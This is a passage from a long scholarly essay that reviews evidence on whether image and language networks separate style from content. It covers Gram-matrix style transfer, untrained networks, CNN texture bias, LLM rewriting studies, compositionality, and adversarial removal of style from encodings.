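Gram matrices also only partly match human judgements of texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used each of 12 trained networks to compute Gram matrices for 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as "striped" and "woven", then grouped the pictures by the similarity of their matrices. The best groupings carried about 2.7 bits of information about the human categories, out of a possible 5.5. Networks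 that better predicted brain activity and human object recognition did no better on this test. Clustering only picks up the most prominent similarities, so a classifier trained on the human labels might recover more from the same matrices.

The filters still matter, because matching only the distribution of single-pixel colours would transfer the painting's palette but not its brushwork. This leaves open whether useful filters have to be learned.

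### Style transfer with untrained networks

The first evidence on whether the method needs learned filters came from Gatys and colleagues' texture study. When they replaced VGG-19's weights with random numbers, the method failed to produce textures, so they concluded that learned filters were crucial.

A year later, Gatys and Bethge were on a team that reached the opposite conclusion. In *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016) generated textures by matching the Gram matrix of a single layer of random filters. With filters of eight sizes, from 3 to 55 pixels wide, the textures often rivalled those from the trained VGG-19 and sometimes looked better, especially for regular patterns such as brick walls. Random filters also did at least as well as single-layer filters fitted to natural images. The researchers suggested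 that the earlier test may have failed because the search stopped too soon, and they multiplied their loss by ten million to prevent this.

However, their samples were less varied than those from VGG-19. In some unpublished trials with deeper random networks, the search reproduced the source picture exactly. Some of the visual quality may therefore come from staying close to the original, which is a weaker achievement than producing a new example of the same texture. Even so, the conference version, *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2017), concluded that generating high-quality natural textures does not require depth, pooling or training.

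He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, extended the result from textures to style transfer. They kept VGG-19's architecture, set its weights at random and rescaled each layer's contribution to the loss. They judged the results in the styles of van Gogh, Munch, Picasso, Matisse and Monet comparable to those from the trained network, although the trained network produced slightly smoother lines.

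But the weights He and colleagues used were not purely random. Starting with the first layer, they drew several sets of weights, tried to rebuild a picture of a monkey from each set's responses, and kept the set that gave the best reconstruction. They then fixed that layer and moved on to the next. Du, in *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?*, objects that this is a weak form of training, even if it uses only one image. Du also points out that they added a smoothness term to the loss, so they did not directly compare trained and untrained weights.

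Du's own study makes that comparison with the same algorithm and architecture throughout. It starts the search from the photograph, as many users of the method do, instead of from noise. The first finding was that removing the content loss made no visible difference. The photograph's content is already in place when the search begins, and the style loss ignores most of the layout, so lowering it rarely requires moving objects. In this setup, the method can keep the content without using any content representation.

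The content loss does matter in other setups. Gatys and colleagues usually started from noise, so without a content loss the photograph would have had no influence on the result.

With the content loss removed, Du tried different weights for the style calculation. Randomly setting each weight to +0.1 or −0.1, and every bias (a constant that each filter adds to its response) to 0.5, worked almost as well as using the trained weights. The size of the weights mattered a good deal. Removing pooling changed little, but removing the rectifiers, which set negative responses to zero, clearly changed the result. Du then replaced the deep network with a single random layer applied to five versions of the image, each blurrier and smaller than the last, and this still transferred style to some extent.

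These are judgements by eye, not measurements, and they cover only a handful of images from one architecture. Still, the comparison fairly clearly implies that a successful transfer is very weak evidence that a network has learned to represent style, because untrained networks can produce similar pictures.

### Why VGG transfers style better than ResNet

ResNet, a later design than VGG, recognises objects more accurately but gives worse style transfers, although Gatys and colleagues' explanation suggests that networks that recognise objects better might also separate style better. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, traced much of the difference in style transfer quality to ResNet's residual connections, which add the input of each block of layers to its output.

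A rectifier removes negative values before each block, so the block's input is never negative. Large responses can therefore keep growing from block to block unless the network subtracts an equally large amount. By the deepest layers, a few responses are much larger than the rest, and the Gram matrix has a few enormous entries. These entries dominate the style loss because it squares its errors. A 10% error gives a squared error of 0.25 on an entry of 5 but 2,500 on an entry of 500. The search therefore matches a few strong patterns well and the rest of the style poorly.

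Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on networks with purely random weights. Removing the residual connections from a ResNet greatly improved its transfers, and adding them to a network resembling VGG ruined its transfers. They also found a remedy that leaves the network alone. Before calculating the losses, they applied a softmax, which shrinks the peaks and makes the responses more even:

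σ(F_ik) = exp(F_ik) / Σ_mn exp(F_mn)

In a user study, people chose which of two pictures looked more like the style image. They chose the smoothed version 83.0% of the time for a trained ResNet and 84.3% of the time for one with random weights. They also chose the trained ResNet with smoothing over the ordinary trained VGG 66.7% of the time. These figures measure only the style match, because nobody judged how well the pictures kept their content.

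The smoothing result makes ResNet's original failure weaker evidence about its representations. ResNet's responses already contained usable information about style, but the plain Gram matrix extracted it poorly. The same peaks might help explain why ResNets were the main exception in Saha and colleagues' search for separate content and style directions, although that search used linear maps rather than Gram matrices.

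### What training still contributes

Du rounded each trained weight to +0.1 or −0.1, depending on whether it was above or below its layer's average, and got visibly better results than with random signs. Every weight in both networks had the same size, so the improvement must come from the pattern of signs that training had produced. Du concludes that something significant still requires training.

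Training may matter more for content. Kun He and colleagues rebuilt photographs from single layers of the trained and random networks. Every convolutional and pooling layer of the random network allowed a nearly photographic reconstruction, while the trained network's last pooling layer rarely preserved even the contours. Gatys and colleagues called the higher layers a content representation because they keep the objects and lose the fine detail. The random network's higher layers keep the detail, so that description doesn't fit them. Training seems to produce at least part of this abstraction, even if style transfer can work without training.

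The random-weight experiments are also mainly about one method. They do not explain the results of swapping prompts in the image generator Flux, where some blocks controlled the object and others the style, because that work did not use a Gram matrix. The experiments undermine the inference from good pictures to separate representations, but they do not show that trained networks lack such representations. Determining whether a particular network has them requires more direct tests.

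### Do classifiers learn to ignore style?

Gatys and colleagues suggested that networks separate content from style because recognising objects requires invariance to appearance. We can test this by changing an object's appearance and seeing whether the network still recognises it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this with style transfer in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Their best-known image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

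The researchers made 1,280 of these "cue conflict" images by applying the Gatys algorithm to objects and textures from 16 categories. They showed the images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. The researchers concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

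They also used AdaIN, the faster method that transfers means and standard deviations, to repaint all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The ordinary ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five predictions for 92.9% of normal photographs but only 16.4% of the repainted ones. The same architecture trained on the repainted images scored 79.0% on new repainted images and 82.6% on normal photographs. Its shape bias in the cue conflict test was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network.

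The fall to 16.4% is a serious problem for the invariance explanation, because a network that had learned to ignore appearance should not have fallen so far. The architecture can learn much more invariance, but training on ordinary photographs does little to encourage it, since appearance helps identify the objects in them. Elephant skin, for example, is excellent evidence of an elephant. However, some of the fall may come from damage to the content, because style transfer also distorts edges and small shapes.

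That caveat is central to the dispute over texture bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three criticisms of the cue conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The "texture" in the images includes colours and pieces of contour. It covers the background as well as the object, so the texture category takes up more of the image. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

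Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. They smoothed the image to reduce texture. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into square tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Texture reduced | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
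|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95% | 96% | 76% |

They conclude that standard networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence. The results are good evidence that networks can do without much of the texture in ordinary photographs. But the comparison between cues is uneven. By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical smoothing setting left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only about 18% of the shape information. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% could exist because they disrupted local shape more thoroughly. They acknowledge that neither method removes a cue completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

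Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When convolutional networks could output any ImageNet label, their answers matched the shape in only 4% of the cue conflict images and the texture in 21%. A bias score based on so few recognised images can be misleading. They also argue that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture. Their own test shows shape and texture in separate images, using categories that people and networks can recognise from one cue alone. A texture preference of 0.5 would mean equal sensitivity to both. ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue conflict images.

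The two scores measure somewhat different things, because a network could recognise shape and texture equally well when each appears alone, yet classify by texture when the two conflict. Kim's group also chose ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, so a score near 0.5 is weak evidence about the mix of cues in ordinary photographs.

The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture looks too strong, because the result depends heavily on the test and on how the network was trained. The evidence against the invariance explanation is more robust. A standard ResNet-50 relies on local detail far more than people do, whether we call that detail "texture" or "local shape", and such detail is a large part of what style transfer changes.

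Kim and colleagues also tested whether the stylised images themselves separate shape from texture. If style transfer kept an object's shape intact, networks that recognise a category's silhouettes and edges well should also recognise its shapes in the stylised images. Shape recognition in those images tracked performance on edges but not on silhouettes, and recognition of the supposed texture cue also tracked performance on shape. People agreed fairly well about which shape they saw (0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about texture (0.29). So the Gatys algorithm does not fully separate shape from texture even in its outputs.

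## The case that language models recombine meaning and style when they rewrite

Sceptics could object that Gatys and colleagues decided in advance what would count as style in their image method, because they defined it with the Gram matrix. A language model that rewrites text from an instruction has no built-in definition of style, such as a formula for formality, and it processes the instruction and the source text through the same layers. If it separates style from content, it must have learned to do so in training.

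Suppose a user types "Rewrite this more casually" and then the sentence "The nurse did not say that every patient had left." As the model generates the rewrite, its weights stay fixed, and attention brings in information from both the instruction and the source. After "The nurse", the instruction should make "didn't" more likely than "did not", and the source should keep the negation from moving to "every patient".

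Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe this as a form of pattern completion. A model trained to predict the next token will continue a familiar kind of task the way such texts usually continue. Models with only this training often need worked examples in the prompt, while further training on human ratings makes them much better at following instructions without examples.

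### An early test with unusual styles

In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) showed that a general-purpose model could rewrite text in a style without seeing any examples of that style. They mainly used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. When given only an instruction, the conversational version of LaMDA returned no usable rewrite 25.4% of the time.

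To solve this, the researchers began the prompt with seven worked examples of other kinds of rewriting. Each example had a text in curly braces, a phrase such as "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more flowery", and the rewrite in braces. In that example, "the bell ringing" became "the peals of the jangling bell". The prompt ended with a new text and the style the user wanted. For the conversational version, the researchers formatted the same examples as a dialogue, and the share of unusable answers fell to 0.6%.

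They tested six requests on 50 sentences from short stories: make the text more descriptive, more comic or more melodramatic, add a metaphor, or include the word "park" or "balloon". Three raters scored each result from 1 to 100 for style and for meaning. Both scores were almost as high as those for the researchers' own rewrites. In the melodramatic version of one sentence, an old man in a weatherbeaten coat became "a grizzled old man, the light of life faded from his sunken eyes".

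The meaning scores were lenient, however. Raters were told to accept extra information and any change of meaning that the new style required. Under their guide, an angrier version of "I love this store" could describe the store as horrible and still score 100 for meaning. The model's rewrites also averaged 107 characters, against 66 for the originals. The study is good evidence that a general model can produce many styles on request, but much weaker evidence that it preserves the content.

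The prompt's examples also included changes of subject. One made a sentence "about clowns" by changing a man ringing a bell outside a grocery store into a man holding balloons outside a circus. When 30 creative writers tried the method in a text editor, they asked for rewrites "to be about mining" as well as "to be less diabolical". The same kind of instruction can therefore change either content or style, so the model's ability to follow it is not evidence that the model separates the two where a reader would.

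### Imitating ordinary writers

A prompt that names a style, such as "a cow by Rembrandt" for an image generator, already separates the style from the content. Imitating an author from writing samples is a harder test, because each sample has its own content and the system has to work out which features are the author's style.

Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *HyperStyler*, built a specialised system for this task. It starts with a model that paraphrases text, in which an encoder processes the source and a decoder writes the new version. A separate network, trained to recognise style regardless of topic, turns each of the author's samples into a style vector sᵢ. HyperStyler then combines the vectors:

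z = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ

The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for samples whose style suits the source text. Another network uses z to adjust the decoder, so the style information never enters the encoder's representation of the source.

The researchers compared HyperStyler with several other systems, including two general models that worked from a prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Raters judged each system's rewrites for the same 100 pairs of source and target authors from Reddit. For style, they read eight samples by the target author and chose whether that author was more likely to have written the source text or the rewrite. The style score is the share of cases in which at least two of the three raters chose the rewrite, so guessing would give about 0.5. For content, they gave a 0 if less than half of the content in the two texts matched, a 1 if 50–75% did, and a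 2 if at least 75% did.

The last two columns of the table show results for a larger set of Reddit rewrites, scored by a network that compares authors' styles. The second-to-last column shows the rewrites' distance from the source author as a fraction of the distance between the source and target authors. The last column shows how much of the gap in similarity to the target author the rewrites closed, as a share of the whole gap.

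| | Style (0–1) | Content (0–2) | Distance from source author | Gap to target closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperStyler | 0.61 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

A style score of 0.47 means that GPT-5.4's rewrites looked no more like the target author's work than the untouched source texts did. The rewrites were almost as far from the source author's style as the target author's style was, but mostly in the wrong direction. This may be because a general model has a strong default style. Reif and colleagues noticed something similar with LaMDA, whose plain paraphrases already struck raters as rather formal and melodramatic.

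These style scores are noisy. The raters' agreement was only 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and with 100 pairs a score could easily be off by 0.05 or more. The difference between HyperStyler and GPT-5.4 was statistically significant, but Llama's 0.59 is too close to HyperStyler's score for us to conclude that prompting can't transfer style.

The content scores are a bigger problem for the claim that these systems change style alone. They are all just above 1, the score for texts that share large parts but differ significantly. In one of HyperStyler's better rewrites, the source said that approximately 35 people had come, so there was plenty of beer. The rewrite put the beer first and then added "because 35 people attended!!" Swapping individual words could not have reversed the two facts while keeping the link between them, but the rewrite also dropped "approximately". In a worse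 case, Shin and colleagues report that the system added "AJ Green is a good player" when rewriting a complaint about early-season sports rankings.

HyperStyler's designers gave style a separate route, as Ghiasi and colleagues did for paintings, so its results can't show that networks separate style from content on their own. The results do show that it matters how an author's samples are combined. When the researchers simply averaged the samples instead of favouring the most suitable ones, the rewrites kept more of the content but closed only 10% of the gap to the target author. People write differently about different subjects, so a system that recombines content and style also has to choose a version of the style that suits the content.

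### Turning a style into an instruction

If a style is separate from any particular content, a model should be able to extract it from one text and use it in another. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) tested this by converting a text's style vector into an English instruction.

They first compiled 1,010 style features in 26 categories, such as tone, punctuation and sentence structure. Typical features are "Use all caps for emphasis" and "Use compound sentences for clarity". Each style prompt combined one to ten features. They gave these prompts to three language models, along with 300,000 real questions from Reddit, StackExchange and Yahoo Answers. Each model answered every question in two styles, which produced 1.8 million texts using 434,535 different style prompts.

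A style model, trained to recognise authors, turned each text into a vector. The researchers then trained a small network to convert that vector into 20 token-like vectors, from which a language model with fixed weights had to write out the original style prompt. For one text, the language model wrote an instruction to use a poetic, descriptive style and begin successive sentences with the same words.

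In the more important test, the researchers applied the recovered instruction to a different question and measured the distance between the style vectors of the original text and the new answer. A smaller distance means a closer match in style.

| Method | Match to model-written text | Match to human-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered instruction | 26.1 | 27.7 |
| Best method that showed the model the original text | 35.4 | 35.5 |
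| TinyStyler, a style-transfer system | 50.0 | 54.7 |

The recovered instruction also gave the closest match when measured with two other style models, so the result doesn't depend on the model that supplied the vectors. Surprisingly, the instruction worked better than showing the language model the text it was supposed to imitate. This may be because that text also contains a topic and an argument, which can distract from its style, while the instruction contains little except the style.

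This is some of the best evidence that a style can be reused with unrelated content. But as Kim and Jurgens make clear, the models wrote new answers and had no original content to preserve, so this is not evidence about rewriting. Some of the 1,010 features also affect what a text says. A writer told to give minimal supporting explanation will leave out reasons, and categories such as "Information Density" and "Temporal Focus" are partly about content.

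The style vectors also come from a separate network whose training encouraged it to pick up style, not from the internal states of the models that wrote the answers. Decoding an instruction from them shows that style is readable in that network, but a general model might store the same information very differently.

### The argument from free recombination

These results suggest an argument that goes beyond what the systems can do to how they do it:

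1. A language model can apply many styles to many contents, including combinations that a user has only just thought of.
2. The possible combinations far outnumber those in the training data, so the model cannot have memorised all of its rewrites.
3. The best explanation of its success with new combinations is that it represents what a text says apart from how the text says it, and recombines the two.

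Therefore, language models probably have separate representations of content and style.

Much of the argument rests on the number of possible pairings of meaning and style. Kim and Jurgens's 1,010 features and 300,000 questions allow 303 million pairings, using one feature at a time. A system that stored every pairing separately would need 303 million entries, while one that learned the features and questions separately would need only 301,010. It could also immediately apply a new style to every old question.

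Reif and colleagues provide the broadest support for the claim that models can apply many styles to many contents, although their raters allowed the content to change. Kim and Jurgens support the part of that claim about reusing styles. Shin and colleagues' results are mixed, because GPT-5.4 kept about as much content as the specialised system but failed to capture the author's style.

The claim about memorisation needs more care than the multiplication suggests. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, asked models to write a few sentences on a given topic, such as sewing, while using several skills at once. Some of the skills, such as metaphor, are matters of style, and others are closer to reasoning. If a skill appears in a fraction p_s of the sentences in a corpus, a topic appears in a fraction p_t, and the corpus has L sentences, the expected number of sentences that combine k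 particular skills with one topic is

p_sᵏ p_t L

This assumes that skills and topics occur independently. Yu and colleagues used a large open dataset to estimate upper limits of 0.0144 for p_s, 0.0022 for p_t and 50 billion for L. With those figures, the formula gives:

| Skills combined with one topic | Expected examples in the corpus, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 million |
| 2 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 330 |
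| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.001 |

A model could therefore have seen many examples of one style with one topic. Memorisation becomes implausible only at about five skills. In the strictest version of the test, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill combinations, with three attempts at each. The corpus could have contained at most about 7% of those combinations, so at least five in twelve of its successes were probably new. At six skills, GPT-4's success rate was 8%, and almost all of the successes must have been new. Like Kim and Jurgens's experiment, this test involved writing new text, so it shows that models can combine requirements in new ways but not that they can preserve meaning.

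Rewriting has an advantage here because the model must preserve the content of a specific text, not just its topic. A corpus may contain thousands of casual sentences about hospitals but no casual version of the nurse sentence, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised the whole rewrite. It could still have memorised smaller edits, such as changing "did not" to "didn't", which work in almost any sentence and don't require a representation of what the sentence means.

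None of these experiments directly tests whether separate representations of content and style are the best explanation. Such a mechanism would explain why the same instruction works on unrelated texts, why a model can follow many different instructions on the same text, and why some rewrites reorganise a sentence while keeping the relations between its facts. A collection of small edits would have to be very large and well coordinated to do all this. That makes separate representations a good hypothesis, but the argument for them is only as strong as the case against other explanations.

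The behaviour itself supports only one of the four claims about separating style and content, output control, and supports it imperfectly. If the model does recombine separate representations of style and content, that would also support readability and independent change, because it should be possible to read each representation and alter it without altering the other. It would not support composition, because the content could still be a single code with no meaningful parts.

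### Behaviour as evidence of structure

Inferring internal structure from new combinations has a long history in philosophy. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, describe it as an inference to the best explanation from the "behavioral signatures" of compositionality. One signature is systematicity. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".

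A toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans illustrates the problem. It has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 parts and a rule for combining them, while another might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Both would use the 100 sentences in exactly the same way. To tell them apart, Evans proposed teaching each speaker one sentence with a new name and seeing whether they immediately understood that name with the other nine predicates. Only the speaker who knows the parts should be able to do this.

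Kim and Jurgens's experiment has a similar form, since it takes a style from one text and tries it with a new question. This makes it more useful to the argument than many successes with familiar styles would be. Russin and colleagues, however, discuss compositional behaviour in general, not style transfer. They argue that modern networks can plausibly reproduce the behaviour that critics once thought was beyond them, and treat whether the networks do so by implementing a traditional system of symbols and rules as a separate question.

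Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give an example of compositionality in language models that is closer to style transfer. A model writes a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. The poem combines a style with content that rarely, if ever, appears in that style, but the model is writing something new, not rewriting an existing proof. They mention the example only briefly, alongside other evidence that models can combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

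But Griffiths and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson about mechanisms. Cognitive scientists used to treat such behaviour as evidence that human minds manipulate symbols. Neural networks without built-in symbols now behave in similar ways, so Griffiths and colleagues think the behaviour is weaker evidence for symbols in either minds or networks. They distinguish the abstract problem a system solves from the procedure it uses to solve it. So "keep the content and change the style" may accurately describe the problem of rewriting without describing what happens inside the model.

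Millière and Buckner reach a similar position by comparing language models with Blockhead, an imaginary machine that answers every question by looking up a response its programmers stored in advance. They argue that language models are more than Blockheads because they can flexibly blend patterns from their training data into new text. They also think that success on tests of new combinations is tentative evidence that networks can manage without rigid built-in rules. But they say behaviour alone cannot settle whether a network has the discrete parts of a traditional symbol system or some other structure. Researchers have to examine the network's hidden states to find out. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, but they look for the roles of words in a sentence, not for style.

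## The case that text can be rewritten without separating style from meaning

The argument from free recombination depends on separate representations being the best explanation of good rewriting. Before large language models could rewrite text from a prompt, researchers tried to build separate representations of content and style. The "content" representations usually still contained the style, and systems that did not separate the two rewrote text at least as well.

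### An encoder, a style label and a decoder

Text researchers first adopted a design from image work in which an encoder turns a sentence into a vector z, which should hold the content but not the style. A decoder then writes a sentence from z and a label y for the desired style. To rewrite a sentence in another style, the system keeps z and changes y.

The difficulty lies in training it, because collections of the same sentences in two styles are rare. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, used two unmatched collections instead, with 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences from restaurant reviews on Yelp. The encoder E and the decoder G first learn to reproduce each sentence x in its own style, by minimising the average of

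L_rec = −log p_G(x | y, E(x, y))

This alone doesn't teach the system to rewrite. The encoder could put everything into z, sentiment included, and the decoder could then ignore the label. One of Shen's versions therefore adds a discriminator D, a classifier that guesses from z which collection a sentence came from. If z₁ comes from the first collection and z₂ from the second, and D(z) is the probability that D gives to the first, the discriminator's loss is

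L_adv = −log D(z₁) − log(1 − D(z₂))

When D gives the right answer a probability of 90% both times, the loss is about 0.21. When it can't tell and says 50% both times, the loss is about 1.39. The discriminator learns to lower this number, and the encoder learns to raise it while still letting the decoder reproduce the sentence:

min over E and G, max over D, of L_rec − λ L_adv

The weight λ sets how much defeating the discriminator counts. Ideally, the contest ends with a z that carries no trace of the style.

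In practice, a separate classifier classified only 48.3% of this version's rewrites as having the new sentiment. That share rose to 78.4% when Shen and colleagues gave the discriminators the decoder's hidden states over the whole sentence, not just the encoding the decoder starts from. These discriminators compare the decoder's states for a rewrite with its states for a real sentence in the target style. Even so, human judges found that this second version changed the sentiment and kept the content in only 41.5% of cases.

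In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues used a cipher that replaced every word with a code word, so changing the "style" could not change the meaning. They scored the deciphered sentences with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference. The version with a discriminator on the encoding scored 7.2, the better version 57.4, and a system trained on matched pairs 97.2. Matching the encodings was not enough to decipher the sentences accurately, even though content and style were independent by design.

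Sentiment is a poor example of style. The better version turned "consistently slow" into "consistently fast", which reverses the claim about the restaurant. Researchers used sentiment because star ratings supply ready-made labels, and "content" in these experiments often means little more than topic and sentence structure. This makes the experiments weaker evidence for or against the idea that style itself can be separated from content.

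### Recovering what the discriminator missed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether a discriminator performing at chance shows that the encoder has removed the style. Each encoder was trained to help predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to detect its author's race, gender or age. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same encodings. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every case.

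| Attribute and main task | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment task | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, mention task | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, mention task | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, mention task | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in every case. For gender, 8.5 of the original 10.1 points above chance remained after a removal that looked complete. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and groups of adversaries helped in some cases, but none removed the attributes completely. A program inferred the "race" labels partly from the words in the tweets, so they are really labels of dialect and are closer to style than the name suggests.

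Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, ran the same kind of test for sentiment on a style-transfer system, which, unlike these encoders, rewrites text. They found a much larger gap.

| Weight on defeating the discriminator | Discriminator during training | Fresh classifier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
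| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

A classifier that read the original sentences scored 97.7%, so even the strongest adversarial training hid rather little.

One way this can happen is that the encoder keeps changing as the discriminator learns. Suppose the encoder stores sentiment as a single number, +1 for positive and −1 for negative. Once the discriminator has learned this rule, the encoder can swap the signs. The discriminator is then wrong until it learns the new rule, and the encoder can swap them again. The discriminator's accuracy may average 50% even though the number perfectly encodes the sentiment at every moment. A fresh classifier can learn the rule because the encoder has stopped changing. Elazar and Goldberg also found evidence that rare words contribute, perhaps because training doesn't adjust their vectors often enough to remove the traces of a dialect.

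Researchers later tried other ways to separate content from style. Troiano and colleagues describe a system that minimises an upper limit on the information shared by the content code and the style code, while maximising the information that the codes carry about the sentence.

The recovery tests show that z contains style, but they don't show that style and content are inseparable within it. If the first half of z held the content and the second half held the style, a newly trained classifier would recover the style perfectly, but each half could still be changed without affecting the other. To find out whether z can be divided this way, researchers would have to search it for separate directions, as Saha and colleagues did with vision models, and then edit them.

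### Rewriting with the style left in

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that a style-free encoding was neither easy to get nor necessary, so they dropped the discriminator. Their system still has an encoder e, a decoder d and a style label, but it learns from two other exercises:

L = λ_AE · [−log p_d(x | e(x_c), y)] + λ_BT · [−log p_d(x | e(x̃), y)]

In the first exercise, the system reconstructs the sentence from x_c, a copy with some words missing and others out of order. The damage may have removed the words that showed the style, so the decoder learns to use the label y. The second exercise is back-translation, a technique from machine translation. The system rewrites x in another style to get x̃, then learns to turn x̃ back into x. If x is the formal nurse sentence, the system generates a casual version and learns to produce the formal original from it. This creates matched pairs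 without anyone having to write them.

The decoder only has to "overwrite" the old style with the new one, as Subramanian and colleagues put it, and nothing pushes the old style out of the encoding. On a standard set of Yelp sentences, their system produced the requested sentiment 85% of the time, with a BLEU score of 24.2 against human rewrites. Their system with a discriminator scored 71% and 15.7, but it also lacked back-translation and attention. A fairer comparison adds only a discriminator to the full system. Accuracy then fell from 80% to 78% and BLEU from 25.8 to 25.1, so trying to remove the style did not improve either score.

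However, back-translation doesn't ensure that a rewrite keeps the meaning. If the system always changes "beard" to "hair" when it makes a man's post sound like a woman's, it will then be trained to change "hair" back to "beard", which reinforces the swap. One of the published examples makes almost exactly this change, and also changes a Viking to a mermaid.

In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) later asked people to judge the system's formal and informal rewrites. The judges rated fewer than 25% of them as paraphrases of the source, and a newer system did no better. So although there is good evidence that a system with a mixed encoding can change style, there is only weak evidence that it keeps the meaning.

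### The cost of removing style

In *Style versus Content*, Jafaritazehjani, Lecorvé and colleagues (2020) took the failure to separate style from content as a finding about style itself. They started from the better of Shen's two versions and built four variants. Some had a separate decoder for each sentiment, some fed the encoding to the decoder again at every word, and one replaced the encoder with ELMo, a network already trained on general text. For each system, they trained a classifier to recover the source text's sentiment from the encoding.

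| System | Sentiment recovered from encoding | Rewrites with new sentiment | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 99.97% | 78.8% | 0.925 |
| Original, encoding repeated | 98.39% | 66.0% | 0.930 |
| Separate decoders | 97.56% | 94.4% | 0.910 |
| ELMo encoder | 93.84% | 39.3% | 0.895 |
| Separate decoders, encoding repeated | 91.85% | 90.7% | 0.860 |

Content similarity compares the word vectors of source and rewrite after removing sentiment words. Random sentences score 0.817, so the useful range is narrow.

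Apart from the top two rows, the systems with less sentiment in their encodings also preserved less content. Jafaritazehjani and colleagues suggest that encoders also lose content when they remove style, as happened in the toy state (c, c + s) when deleting style turned the content into a meaningless 1.5. Human judges confirmed part of the trade-off, finding that separate decoders changed the sentiment more often than the original design (67.6% against 58.3%) but kept the content less often (41.6% against 52.2%).

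The paper concludes that style "cannot be usefully separated from content" in these systems, at least when sentiment is the style. This fairly describes the five systems, but they are a weak test of whether separation is possible. Their discriminators evaluated the decoder's output, not the encoding, so training put little direct pressure on the encoder to remove sentiment. A recovery rate of 99.97% is therefore unsurprising. The systems were also tested only on sentiment, which is partly content.

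ELMo gave the oddest of the five results, because it was by far the worst at changing sentiment even though its encoding held less sentiment than most. Jafaritazehjani and colleagues think a single decoder may need information about the source sentence's style to determine whether to copy the sentence or change it. But they kept ELMo's weights fixed while the other encoders adapted to the task, so the poor result may have little to do with style.

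### How a direct mapping can work

A small example shows why a rewriter doesn't need an encoding with separate parts. Suppose the encoder gives each combination of content and style an arbitrary number:

| | Formal source | Casual source |
|---|---|---|
| The patients left | 3 | 1 |
| The patients stayed | 2 | 4 |

A decoder can rewrite every sentence perfectly if it has learned eight responses, one for each pairing of a numeric code with a requested style. Given code 3 or 1 and a request for casual text, it writes that the patients cleared out. The code, like the row number in the table of finished rewrites, has no separate parts for content and style.

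With many contents and styles, such a scheme would run into the memorisation problem from the argument for free recombination. A system that copes with new sentences has to exploit what the versions of a sentence have in common. If it works perfectly, then for any content c, source styles s₁ and s₂ and target style ỹ,

d(e(c, s₁), ỹ) = d(e(c, s₂), ỹ)

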